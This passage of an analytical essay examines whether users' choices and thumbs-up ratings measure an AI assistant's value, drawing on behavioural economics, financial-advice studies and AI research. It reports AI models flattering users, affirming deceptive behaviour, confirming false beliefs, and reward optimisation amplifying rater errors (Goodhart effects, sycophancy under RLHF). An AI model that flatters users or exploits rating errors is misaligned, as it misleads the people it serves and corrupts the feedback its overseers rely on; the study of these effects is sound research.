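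The method depends on separating the options from the conditions of choice, which Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions. These include when the decision is made, how an app presents the options and which one is the default. They suggest testing whether something is a condition by imagining that someone else makes the decision. A red car is still red if someone else picks it, so colour belongs to the option. "Chosen by me this afternoon" is no longer true if someone else chooses, so timing is a condition. They admit that other cases are harder. When a user picks between two replies from an assistant, the order of the replies on the screen is clearly a condition, but a compliment in one of them could be part of what she is getting or just something that sways her judgment of the advice.

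Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to leave out some choices, such as those made when someone was confusing or manipulating the chooser. That would be a reason to disregard the extra trades people made to earn worthless points in Ontario's trading experiment. In the earlier example, selling becomes better than holding if the analyst leaves out the afternoon decision, and the reverse if she leaves out the morning one. Some would favour the morning decision because the trader was calmer, others the afternoon one because only then did she know what the loss felt like. Bernheim and Rangel say that the pattern of choices cannot settle which decision to leave out, so answering that question requires further evidence.

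### Traders who had to file a plan

Heimer and colleagues looked for such evidence in a study published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025. They first examined the records of 187,521 traders in more than 150 countries who used one online broker between June 2013 and August 2015. Most of the trading was in contracts on exchange rates, and the median position used borrowing to multiply the trader's stake a hundredfold. Unusually, the broker required anyone opening a position to enter both a loss limit and a gain limit, the prices at which it would automatically close the position. These limits recorded the trader's ex-ante plan, the one made before any gains or losses arrived. Traders could later move either limit or close the position by hand, and the broker recorded that too.

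The largest group of traders, 46%, usually planned to stop sooner after losses than after gains, for example by accepting a loss of up to 10% for the chance of gaining 20%. Another 32% usually set the gain limit closer, and 22% usually kept the two limits equally far away, which was the broker's default. The study's main finding concerns the first group.

Once their positions were open, traders tended to do the opposite. When they were losing, they most often moved the loss limit further away. When they were winning, they most often closed the position by hand before it reached the gain limit. Heimer and colleagues found almost the same pattern among positions that started with the tighter limit on losses. Counting the effect of borrowing, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points further away than its loss limit, and closed with a loss limit 5.5 points further away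 than its gain limit. Fewer than 40% of positions ended in a loss, but the losses were much larger than the gains.

This is the disposition effect again, but with the traders' intentions recorded. The trades alone would fit a preference for taking small gains and waiting out large losses, but the plans rule this out for many of the traders. Not every change was necessarily a mistake, because a trader might have moved a limit in response to news. Half of the positions lasted less than 3.6 hours, which leaves little time for news, but the researchers couldn't see what traders believed about future prices.

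Their experiments removed this uncertainty by using coin flips. In the main experiment, 295 people recruited online could bet 50 cents at a time on a fair flip that would either double the stake or lose it. One group could bet only once. A second group could bet up to 26 times, deciding after each result whether to continue. A third group also had up to 26 bets but first set binding limits on their gains and losses. The experiments had 2,621 participants in total.

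Of the people who had to set binding limits, 95% chose to start betting, compared with 82% of those who decided as they went along. The share was at least 20 percentage points lower among people offered only one flip. Among those who started with binding limits, 84% had planned to stop sooner after losses than after gains, and their limits averaged a gain of about $8 and a loss of about $4.

The people who decided as they went did the reverse. Early in the game, those who had lost their first flip were roughly 20 to 27 percentage points more likely to still be betting than those who had won it. Since the coin decided who won, the difference can't be due to the kinds of people in each group. It faded in later rounds. The plans would have led to a gain 40% of the time and a loss 49%, while the people who decided as they went gained 48% of the time and lost 36%. When they did lose, though, they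 lost more than they would have under the plans.

Heimer and colleagues compared several theories of risk and concluded that cumulative prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, fitted best. Suppose a woman may bet $10 on each of two coin flips and plans to stop if she loses the first. Her plan gives her a one-in-four chance of winning $20, a one-in-four chance of breaking even and a one-in-two chance of losing $10. According to the theory, people give too much weight to small chances, so the plan may appeal to her even if she would refuse a single flip. But once she has won the first flip, the second gives her an even chance of ending with $20 or nothing, and she no longer has the small chance of a larger win that attracted her. People also tend to be cautious when they are ahead and to gamble when they are behind. So she reverses her plan, stopping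 with her $10 if she wins the first flip and flipping again if she loses it.

None of these strategies costs money on average, because the coin is fair. If abandoning their plans left people worse off, it was only by the standard of what they had originally wanted. Starting to bet looks like a taste. In a separate experiment, about 96% of people started, whether or not they had been told explicitly that no strategy could improve their average winnings. Chasing losses looks more like a mistake. More people started betting when their limits were binding, presumably because some of them expected to abandon a plan they were free to change.

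That last result doesn't show that people would pay to be bound, because nobody in the experiment had to pay. Heimer and colleagues estimated from simulations that a person who foresaw her own behaviour might pay up to 166% of one round's stake, or about 83 cents, for binding limits. Many people apparently don't foresee it. Among 149 other people who set limits, some learned that they could override theirs, and they were just as willing to start betting as the rest. Of those who then reached a limit, 81% kept betting. Warnings may have a similar weakness. European rules require brokers to notify clients whose portfolios have fallen by 10%. Heimer and colleagues expect most investors to ignore the notice, and some may take more risk because they count on it to stop them.

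### Which choice should count

A conflict between people's plans and actions doesn't show which was the mistake. Heimer and colleagues addressed this in a further study of 160 people by presenting the same options differently to help decide which choices deserve weight. Bernheim and another economist, Dmitry Taubinsky, had outlined this technique in 2018 for applying Bernheim and Rangel's framework. After participants made the first bet and saw the result, the researchers asked for the most they would be willing to lose and to gain in total, including the first bet, instead of asking whether they wanted to bet again. The options were the same as before. For example, someone who had lost one stake and named one stake as her maximum loss was choosing to stop.

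When asked this way, people went back to something like their original plans. They were willing to keep betting much longer after gains than after losses, and whether they had just won or lost made no significant difference. So the experience of losing doesn't by itself change what people want. People seem to focus on the last result when asked "bet again?" and on where they will end up when asked about totals. Heimer and colleagues took this as support for judging people's welfare by their plans.

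This is reasonable evidence for that view. But the new question and the planning question both asked for a maximum loss and a maximum gain, and a critic could say that similar questions tend to get similar answers. Heimer and colleagues also concede that the plans reflect psychological distortions. They explain that people like the plans partly because people give too much weight to the small chance of a big win. Someone who thought clearly about the odds might neither chase losses nor start betting. The plan may therefore be better than what people did but still not be good for them.

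Heimer and colleagues cite research showing that active private traders in these currency contracts lose money on average, so a trader who kept to her limits could still expect a loss. The traders' plans are good evidence that chasing losses was a mistake for many of them, but only weak evidence that opening the positions was sensible. The online experiments used stakes of 50 cents, and the main ones compared groups, so we can't tell from them which individuals would stand by their plans on reflection.

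An assistant's developer rarely has even this much information. A thumbs-up records one reaction under one set of conditions, with no plan to compare it to. The developer could collect something similar to a plan by asking users at the start of a conversation what they want. If a user says "tell me if this is a bad idea" but later doesn't reward replies that do so, the conflict would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the earlier request was wiser.

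### Assistants that learn from choices

Some recent work on AI takes people's choices as the standard. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, considers an AI that chooses on a user's behalf and asks whether it is following her preferences or its own. In the model, each option x has a weight u(x) for the user and a weight v(x) for the AI, and a number α between 0 and 1 measures how often the AI defers to her:

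P(AI chooses x) = α × u(x)/(sum of u) + (1 - α) × v(x)/(sum of v)

With only two options, each fraction is the Bradley-Terry formula in another form. Suppose the user's weights are 3 for Reply A and 1 for Reply B, so she picks Reply A 75% of the time. The AI's own weights are 1 for Reply A and 3 for Reply B. If α is 0.8, the AI picks Reply A with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65%.

Suleymanov calls the similarity of the two sets of weights alignment and calls α compliance. An AI with very different preferences that always defers will choose exactly as a perfectly aligned one does, but it becomes much more dangerous if it starts to defer a little less. A researcher who can observe both the user's choices and the AI's can measure both alignment and compliance, because adding a third option changes the relative odds of the first two in a way that a single set of weights would not.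 If she can observe only the AI's choices and there are at least four options, she can usually recover both sets of weights but can't tell which is the user's.

This helps determine whether an AI has aims of its own, but not whether the user's choices are good for her. A perfectly aligned AI in this model picks Reply A 75% of the time because she does, even if she needs the $2,000 for rent.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI learns more about people from their choices or from their instructions. They had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices and another received her instructions. Both then predicted what she would choose from 13 new pairs. Participants did not know that the researchers would score the AI against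 their new choices, so they had no reason to make themselves predictable.

The AI given people's earlier choices predicted 74% of their new ones, compared with 71% for the AI given their written instructions and 65% for an AI given no information about the person. Two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions, as long as the pairs people chose between weren't too easy. People seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words, because accuracy rose to 73% when Claude wrote the instructions from a person's 13 choices. Choices led to better predictions for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, but people were not significantly better than chance at telling which would work better for them.

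The AI using choices had its greatest advantage over the AI using instructions for people whose decisions broke the standard theory of rational choice under risk. For example, someone might take a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides both probabilities in the first by four, so according to the theory her preference shouldn't change. Each additional reversal like this was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the AI using instructions, but only 2.6 points for the AI using choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. But some of the reversals may be mistakes. Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants corrected their choices after seeing that they had broken a rule they accepted.

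The accuracy score doesn't distinguish tastes from mistakes. If a participant misreads a lottery and picks the worse one, an AI scores a point for expecting the misreading and nothing for picking the lottery she would have wanted had she read it correctly. Ellis and Huang note that when what people say and what they do diverge, for example because of a bias towards the present, their true preferences may be unclear. In Heimer and colleagues' brokerage data, traders often move their loss limits further away when they are losing. An AI trained to predict what these traders would do next would learn this pattern, and if it then managed their accounts by choosing as they would, it would move the limits for them.

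## Checking users' ratings of advice against its quality

A user who rates an assistant's reply is judging advice that she didn't write and may never act on. In finance, the closest counterpart is a client's opinion of her adviser. Research on human advisers mainly shows how good their advice is and whether clients take it. Some recent experiments with AI advisers measure both the quality of the advice and how much people liked it.

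### Human advisers and their clients

Many financial advisers earn their living from fees on what their clients buy. They need clients to like their advice, but they also profit from steering them towards expensive products. To see what advice these incentives produce, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to advisers around Boston, posing as customers with retirement savings to invest. Some expressed mistaken beliefs that tend to produce poor returns, such as that they should buy whatever had risen recently. Others already had a sensible portfolio of index funds, which hold a whole market's shares at low cost.

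The advisers generally left the mistakes uncorrected. Schoar (2015), in *Middle Class Economics Forum*, reports that across more than 250 visits, advisers encouraged index funds in 7.5% and pushed hard for actively managed funds in 50%. Actively managed funds charge more because a manager picks the investments. Advisers seemed to exaggerate a client's misconception when it made an expensive product easier to sell.

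Fees explain this better than flattery does. An adviser who only wanted to please would have praised the index-fund portfolios, but many urged clients who held them to switch. Advisers with a legal duty to act in their clients' interests gave better advice, although people who take on that duty may differ in other ways. Telling clients about the conflict of interest seems to do little. Germany made advisers explain at the start of a session how they are paid, and Schoar reports no noticeable effect.

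*Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012) describes a field study with one of Germany's largest brokerages, which offered about 8,000 randomly chosen active customers unbiased investment advice, free of conflicts of interest. About 5% accepted, or 400 people according to Hackethal and Inderst (2015). They hardly followed the advice, and their portfolios' returns improved little for the risk they were taking.

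The investors who most needed advice were the least likely to accept it. In *Good Financial Advice*, a summary of the study, Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues write that those who accepted were more often male and tended to be older, wealthier, more experienced and more financially sophisticated. They add that the advice was free and would have helped customers who followed it.

The customers who declined never heard the advice, so their refusals give no information about its quality. They may have had decent reasons to decline, since a brokerage's promise of unbiased advice is hard to verify and a consultation takes time. A developer who treated acceptance as approval would mistake these refusals for evidence that the advice was bad. Even a careful satisfaction survey would have covered only the 400 who accepted, and they needed help least. Ratings of AI assistants have a similar gap,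 because most users never rate anything.

### Sixty people and four stocks

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, measured both the quality of advice and people's opinion of it. They recruited 64 people from one university who were interested in investing and analysed the results for 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious investor who wanted regular dividends from well-established companies.

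An AI adviser first interviewed the participant about the investor's preferences, usually for about five minutes. The participant then discussed four stocks with it, one at a time, and ranked them by how much they would want to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored each stock from 0 to 3 by how many of the investor's three main preferences it met. Good advice in this study therefore means helping people find stocks that suit their aims, whether or not the stocks later rise.

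The team compared each participant's ranking with the expert's using Spearman's rank correlation. For four stocks with no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 - (sum of d²)/10

Here d is the difference between a stock's positions in the two rankings. If someone swaps the expert's second and third choices, two stocks are each out of place by one position, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.8. If someone swaps the best and worst stocks, each is out of place by three positions, so the sum is 18 and ρ is -0.8. The average ρ for random rankings is zero.

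Every participant tried two advisers in random order and rated each on seven statements, using a scale from 1 to 7. For 29 of them, one adviser had information only about the stocks, while the other also had notes from the interview. The remaining 31 compared two advisers that both had notes but differed in personality. The researchers instructed one to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other, which they called conscientious, to be reserved, careful and more anxious.

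| Measure | No notes | With notes | Conscientious | Extroverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert's ranking (ρ) | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Understands my needs | 5.76 | 5.72 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| I feel content relying on it | 5.10 | 5.24 | 5.04 | 5.15 |
| Has good knowledge of the stock | 5.69 | 5.69 | 5.96 | 6.08 |
| I am willing to use it | 5.31 | 5.48 | 4.89 | 5.46 |
| Gave me good suggestions | 5.24 | 5.52 | 5.42 | 5.54 |
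| I am satisfied overall | 5.35 | 5.69 | 5.27 | 5.58 |
| Provides the knowledge I need | 5.52 | 5.97 | 5.69 | 5.65 |

Participants' rankings were closer to the expert's when the adviser had notes, but they rated the two advisers similarly, with a statistically significant difference only on the last statement. Takayanagi and colleagues concluded that people couldn't tell the better adviser from the worse one and trusted both equally.

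With only 29 participants, a modest but real preference for the better adviser, the one with notes, could easily have missed statistical significance. That adviser had the higher average on five of the seven statements and tied on a sixth. Among people whose interview had gone well, it was ahead on all seven. But participants rated the two advisers almost identically for understanding their needs, where notes about those needs should have made the most difference.

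The improvement in the rankings is uncertain. If participants' scores varied about as much as random rankings of four stocks would, two equally good advisers would differ by 0.2 or more by chance about one time in five. The evidence is stronger for people whose interview had captured more than half of the investor's preferences. Their rankings averaged 0.48 with the personalised adviser, significantly better than the 0.11 without notes. When the interview had failed, the average was -0.23, so wrong notes may have been worse than none. Differences between participants could explain some of this gap, since someone who understood the story well would probably give better interview answers and rank the stocks better.

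Failed interviews were most common with the story about a risk-taking investor. The AI advisers identified only 53% of that investor's preferences, compared with 50% for guessing and 89% for a human expert. Some participants mixed up technical terms, such as growth stocks and value stocks. The AI sometimes made up preferences, especially when participants hesitated or contradicted themselves.

In the comparison of personalities, people did worse with the extroverted adviser but were more willing to use it again. The difference in willingness is unlikely to be chance, even allowing for the seven questions asked. The difference in rankings is much less certain, because on the same rough assumption as before, equally good advisers would differ by that much about one time in three. People therefore seem to have preferred the extroverted adviser, although nothing suggests that its advice was better.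 Those whose interviews had gone well with both advisers also felt significantly more content relying on the extroverted one.

The advisers' wording suggests why. The extroverted adviser used more positive words, and the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. Takayanagi and colleagues read the conversations and saw that the extroverted adviser emphasized a stock's attractions and passed over serious drawbacks. The two advisers differ much as the cheerful Reply A and the cautious Reply B do in answering the question about call options.

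The study's setting limits how far these results generalize. Participants had no money at stake and were judging whether stocks suited somebody else, so they may have paid less attention than a real investor would. All the advisers ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is far weaker than the leading assistants of 2026. A stronger model would probably conduct better interviews and make fewer things up. But participants struggled to judge the advice largely because they were inexperienced with stocks, and a better model doesn't by itself help an inexperienced person notice when its advice is poor.

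### The same advice in different words

In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied the style of financial advice but kept the facts, figures and recommendation the same. They wrote advice on eight decisions, such as paying off credit card debt or buying travel insurance, and gave each piece three versions: the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant, the measured style of a financial planner and the chatty style of an online forum. Each of 285 American adults rated four pieces of advice.

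Readers scored the planner's style about a third of a standard deviation higher than the AI style on a combined measure of readability, clear reasoning and fit with the situation, and they were less concerned about harm from it. They also thought the forum version suited the situation better and was safer than the AI version, although they rated its source as less knowledgeable. Labelling advice as an expert's work, truthfully or not, raised its scores for knowledge and on the combined measure.

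Readability depends partly on style, so readers weren't wrong to rate it differently across versions. The change in safety ratings is more troubling, because the same recommendation carries the same financial risk in any style. However, people who checked the texts found potentially important extra information in five of the eight sets, mostly in the forum versions, so the versions weren't perfectly matched. Style also had limited influence, since together with the labels, the type of decision and the reader's familiarity with it, style explained only 10% to 15% of the variation in people's judgments of quality, trust and willingness to follow the advice.

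These readers averaged 2.66 correct answers out of 3 on a short test of financial knowledge, so basic knowledge evidently didn't stop style from influencing them.

### Replies that take the user's side

A confident tone can improve the ratings of any advice, but agreement especially appeals to users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this appeal in personal disputes in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

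They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants talked to an AI about a real conflict in their lives. Some got a sycophantic AI that affirmed their behaviour, and others got one that didn't. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

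Repairing a relationship isn't always good for someone. Some people in these conflicts were surely in the right, and some would be better off leaving. But random assignment should have given both groups about the same mix of people in the right and in the wrong, so it was the sycophantic AI's replies, not the facts of the disputes, that made its users more convinced they were right. People gave higher ratings to the AI that had made them surer of themselves without giving them better reasons to be.

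Because the experiment assigned people to flattery at random, the high ratings can't be explained by people who were in the right receiving more agreement. Developers can't rule out that explanation with ordinary rating data, because nobody randomly assigns those users to flattery. The experiment doesn't show which individuals the AI misled or how their relationships turned out.

### Ratings from half a million conversations

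Laboratory participants might rate advice more carelessly than people with real problems. Anthropic checked this using records of conversations with Claude, though it was studying its own product. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could leave a user with false beliefs, give her value judgments that weren't really her own, or lead her to act against her values. An assistant creates this potential when, for example, it confirms a user's suspicion that colleagues are plotting against her or declares her partner toxic. It can also arise when she asks what to write to her partner and sends the assistant's message word for word.

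The word "potential" matters because a conversation doesn't reveal a user's deeper values. Someone may send a message drafted by an AI because it expresses exactly what she feels. Sharma and colleagues therefore rated the risk in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Language models did the rating so that researchers wouldn't have to read users' conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. That test is lenient, since random guesses on a four-level scale would be within one level at least half the time.

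To learn how common the problem is, the researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

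The evidence on approval comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk to users' beliefs, value judgments or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall, and this was true for each kind of risk.

Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns across all the subject areas they examined, so the mix of subjects can't fully explain the low average. Technical conversations may lower it, because a user whose code doesn't run can see the failure and give a thumbs-down, while a chat about her partner has no such test.

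The higher ratings could still be partly deserved. A user who asks for a complete message and gets a good one has reason to be pleased, even if the conversation counts as risky. These records also don't show how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. But whatever makes these conversations risky didn't put users off enough to pull their ratings below average.

### Regret and false belief

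Some conversations contained signs that the risk had become real. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then came back upset, saying that the words weren't really theirs or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Others had adopted false beliefs, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, and had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of them. Most of this second group expressed no regret and still held those beliefs.

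The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average both when users had acted against their values and when they had adopted value judgments that weren't their own. It was above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

The low ratings are partly a result of how Sharma and colleagues identified these cases. Expressions of regret were one of the main signs that a user had acted against her values, and a user who has just said she regrets taking the advice will tend to give it a thumbs-down. A user who did something equally harmful but never mentioned it would not have counted. Still, the contrast helps explain when approval fails. Users can report a harm through their ratings once they have recognised it, but a person who has accepted a false belief doesn't know that anything has gone wrong, and may sincerely give a thumbs-up because she thinks the assistant has uncovered the truth.

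Among detectable cases, the kind that ratings miss was also more common. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in 1.5 million) showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, compared with 0.018% (roughly 270) for actions against a user's values. Both rates are probably underestimates, since users don't have to report back.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risk rose over the year, though it stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues can't identify the cause. One possibility they raise is that as models improve, fewer users complain about simple failures, so risky personal conversations make up more of the rest. If so, progress on easy tasks would gradually remove the most informative ratings and leave a larger share of doubtful ones.

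### Whether a reward model shares the bias

Developers rarely train an assistant only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a bias in those ratings may not appear in the reward model. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic reward model (the company calls it a "preference model") trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used best-of-N sampling, in which an assistant writes N replies to the same message and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. Raising N gives the reward model's scores more influence over the result without retraining the assistant.

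Suppose a quarter of an assistant's replies simply tell the user what to do with her life. If the reward model's scores are unrelated to this feature, about a quarter of the selected replies will have it, however large N is. If such replies tend to score higher than others, their share will grow as N rises, and if they tend to score lower, it will shrink.

The team wrote 3,600 artificial conversations in which a user asked for validation or direction. They kept the 360 most likely to draw out replies that supported disempowerment, for instance by deciding a moral question for the user instead of helping her think about her own values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each conversation, and another model judged whether each reply supported disempowerment. As N increased, the share of selected replies that did so did not change substantially.

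The reward model showed no strong preference for risky conversations, which is better than the thumbs data alone would suggest, since users seemed to favour them. But even though it was trained to favour honest and harmless replies, it didn't reliably give risky replies lower scores. The lack of a strong average preference can also hide opposite errors, with the model scoring risky replies too high for some messages and too low for others.

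The test's messages were artificial and deliberately provocative, and its judging model was erratic. It sometimes treated two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A user who asks a direct question might also reasonably prefer an answer to an invitation to examine her values, so a good reward model shouldn't penalise every reply that the judge flagged. The result covers only a reward model's choice among existing replies, which is a milder use of its scores than training on them.

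### What a user can check before rating

Ratings should be much more reliable when the user can test a reply before judging it. The woman who asks how to place an options order soon finds out whether the button is where the assistant said it was. A programmer can run the code, and someone who wants a shorter email can see whether it is shorter. In such cases the user is often the best available judge, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggested.

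People who can check a reply may still not bother. Bai and colleagues' paid workers approved of broken links that they could have tried. A user who needs a link has more reason to try it, but even then, a quick check covers only part of a reply's quality. For example, code that runs today may have a security flaw that someone exploits next year.

When the harm from bad advice comes later, ratings collected in hindsight add information, but people may give a single outcome too much weight. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people to imagine entrusting inherited money to an investment adviser. Some learned that a reliable agency had certified their automated adviser as unbiased, and others that it was proven to take account of their investment preferences. Neither assurance had much effect on trust, but news that one investment had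 succeeded or failed changed it substantially, although a single result in a volatile market is mostly luck.

People in that study had good evidence about how the adviser worked and largely ignored it in favour of weaker evidence that was easier to understand. The money was imaginary, and a technical guarantee may mean little to someone who has never seen one. But a user who rates the options advice after the earnings report could make the same mistake. She could thank the assistant for a reckless trade that happened to pay off, or blame it for a sensible warning that made her miss a gain.

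Many replies also mix things the user can check with things she can't. The woman who picked Reply A can confirm its instructions within a minute, but she can't yet know whether its cheerful remark about her timing was right. The instructions deserve her thumbs-up, but because it applies to the whole reply, it also rewards the remark, which she hasn't been able to check.

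## Predicting what training does to the errors in approval

A single mistaken thumbs-up does little harm. But training uses thousands of ratings to find the kinds of reply people approve of most, and those replies may owe more to raters' mistakes than to their own quality. To work out when this will happen, one can split the approval a reply receives, A, into two parts:

A = W + e

Here W is the reply's value to the user, by whatever standard of her interests we adopt, and e is the error, which is approval minus W. Suppose the errors average zero across all the replies an assistant might write. Approval can still be far off for a particular reply. The cheerful reply to the question about call options has a positive error, because the user likes it more than it deserves, and the cautious one has a negative error.

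### Choosing the most approved of sixteen replies

Best-of-n selection, which Sharma and colleagues used to test Anthropic's reward model, is also a simple stand-in for training. Here the assistant keeps whichever of its n replies has the highest approval. If value and error follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected change in value, compared with keeping a reply at random, is:

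change in W = (var W + cov(W,e)) / sd(A) × m(n)

The standard deviation, sd, measures how widely something varies, and the variance, var, is its square. The covariance, cov(W,e), is the correlation between value and error, multiplied by their standard deviations. The covariance is negative if approval tends to overrate bad replies and underrate good ones. The last term, m(n), is the expected highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000.

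On average, the winning reply's approval is m(n) × sd(A) above the mean. Each extra point of approval goes with (var W + cov(W,e)) / var(A) extra points of value. Multiplying these two quantities gives the formula.

Suppose errors vary twice as much as value, with sd(W) = 1 and sd(e) = 2. If their correlation is -0.3, the covariance is -0.3 × 1 × 2, or -0.6. The variance of approval is 1 + 4 - 1.2 = 3.8, so sd(A) is about 1.95. Choosing the most approved of 16 replies raises value by (1 - 0.6) / 1.95 × 1.77, or about 0.36. If the correlation is -0.7, the covariance is -1.4, which is larger in size than the variance of W, and value falls by about 0.48.

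| Correlation between value and error | Change in approval | Change in value | How often the more approved of two replies is the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error at all | +1.77 | +1.77 | 100% |
| 0 | +3.95 | +0.79 | 65% |
| -0.3 | +3.44 | +0.36 | 57% |
| -0.5 | +3.06 | 0 | 50% |
| -0.7 | +2.62 | -0.48 | 41% |

Approval rises in every row, so a developer who tracks only approval can't tell a gain in value from a loss. The last column shows the agreement rate proposed earlier as a test of approval. With normal distributions, this rate drops below 50% exactly when selection starts to do harm.

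When errors are unrelated to value, such as some raters' fondness for bullet points, selection still improves replies, but about four-fifths of the gain in approval is error. A negative correlation between error and value is more dangerous. It arises when the same feature makes a reply worse and more popular, as leaving out a warning might, and the high thumbs-up rates for risky Claude conversations suggest that this sometimes happens. Selecting harder doesn't help, since choosing from 1,000 replies instead of 16 increases the loss in the bottom row from 0.48 to 0.87.

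Value can fall only if the correlation between value and error is below -sd(W)/sd(e), which is -0.5 in this example. When errors vary less than value does, this threshold is below -1, so on these assumptions selection can't lower value. Errors are more likely to vary this little for replies that users can check before rating them than for advice about an options trade.

Collecting more ratings reduces only the errors that raters make independently. Averaging the ratings of 25 people cuts the standard deviation of those errors to a fifth. But if all 25 rate an answer too highly because they enjoy a cheerful remark in it, the average will be too high as well. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that paid raters' working conditions may push many of them towards the same mistakes, and that checking whether raters agree won't remove the errors they share.

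### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution, but actual errors may have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common. Suppose ratings are almost exactly right, except that one reply in 1,000 contains something appealing, such as a promise of certain profit, that makes its approval 20 points too high. Choosing the best of 16 replies raises value by 1.74, nearly as much as perfect ratings would. Choosing the best of 100 raises it by 2.27. But choosing the best of 1,000 raises it by only 1.37, because a set that large usually contains at least one misleading reply, which then gets chosen. A developer who tested the signal on 100 replies at a time would not have seen this drop.

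Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out what happens in the limit, as replies are chosen for ever higher scores. If the errors are independent of value and have light tails, the chosen replies have ever higher value, provided that value has no ceiling. If the errors have much heavier tails than value does, the chosen replies end up no better on average than replies picked at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also shows that the tail of the error matters. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

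The penalty that keeps an assistant close to its starting point doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails. If a certain kind of reply gets a mistaken score of 1,000, and training raises its frequency from once in 100,000 replies to once in 100, the average reward rises by about 10. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the penalty uses to measure how far the model has moved, rises by only about 0.06. It reached values of up to about 100 in Bai and colleagues' training runs. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed rewards, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model.

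Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and found mostly light ones. Even a search for text that would get an extreme score found only small gains. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of all possible text. Other researchers have found that optimizing too hard against reward models lowers the quality of responses. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and value are not independent, which would make correlation between them a more pressing worry than heavy tails.

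Approval can mislead even if it is right on average for good, mediocre and bad replies. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the signal is exact for very good and very bad replies but erratic for those in between. Value has a standard deviation of 1, and the errors, which apply only to replies within 1 point of the average, have a standard deviation of 2. Replies that score above 1.5 have an average value of about 0.70. Those that score above 4 average only about 0.32, because nearly all of them are middling replies with large positive errors.

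### Measuring the direction of the error

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general result that doesn't require normal distributions. It applies to any feature of a reply, such as whether it agrees with a user's false belief. Let g be 1 if a reply agrees and 0 if it corrects the user, and let U be the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than this one. Choosing the best of n replies changes the rate of agreement by:

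n × cov(g, U^(n-1))

Suppose half of the starting model's replies agree with the user and have an average rank of 0.6, while the other half correct the user and have an average rank of 0.4. The covariance between agreement and rank is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. Choosing the better-scoring of two replies raises the rate of agreement by 2 × 0.05, from 50% to 60%.

A similar rule holds for reinforcement learning with a penalty on divergence. When training pressure is weak, the change in a feature is roughly its covariance with the reward divided by λ, the strength of the penalty. If the feature is value and the reward is approval, that covariance is again var W + cov(W,e), so the same condition determines whether users gain or lose. The effect also depends on the starting model. If the model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has few agreeing replies to reinforce, and the rate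 of agreement hardly changes.

Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected her, and public reward models scored them. On about 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Best-of-n selection then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

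These reward models favoured the truth on most questions, but after training, a substantial minority of users with a false belief would hear it confirmed more often. A developer who looked only at the average might miss this and expect training to reduce sycophancy. The test used factual questions with known answers. The minority could be larger or smaller for advice about relationships or risky investments, where the right answers aren't known.

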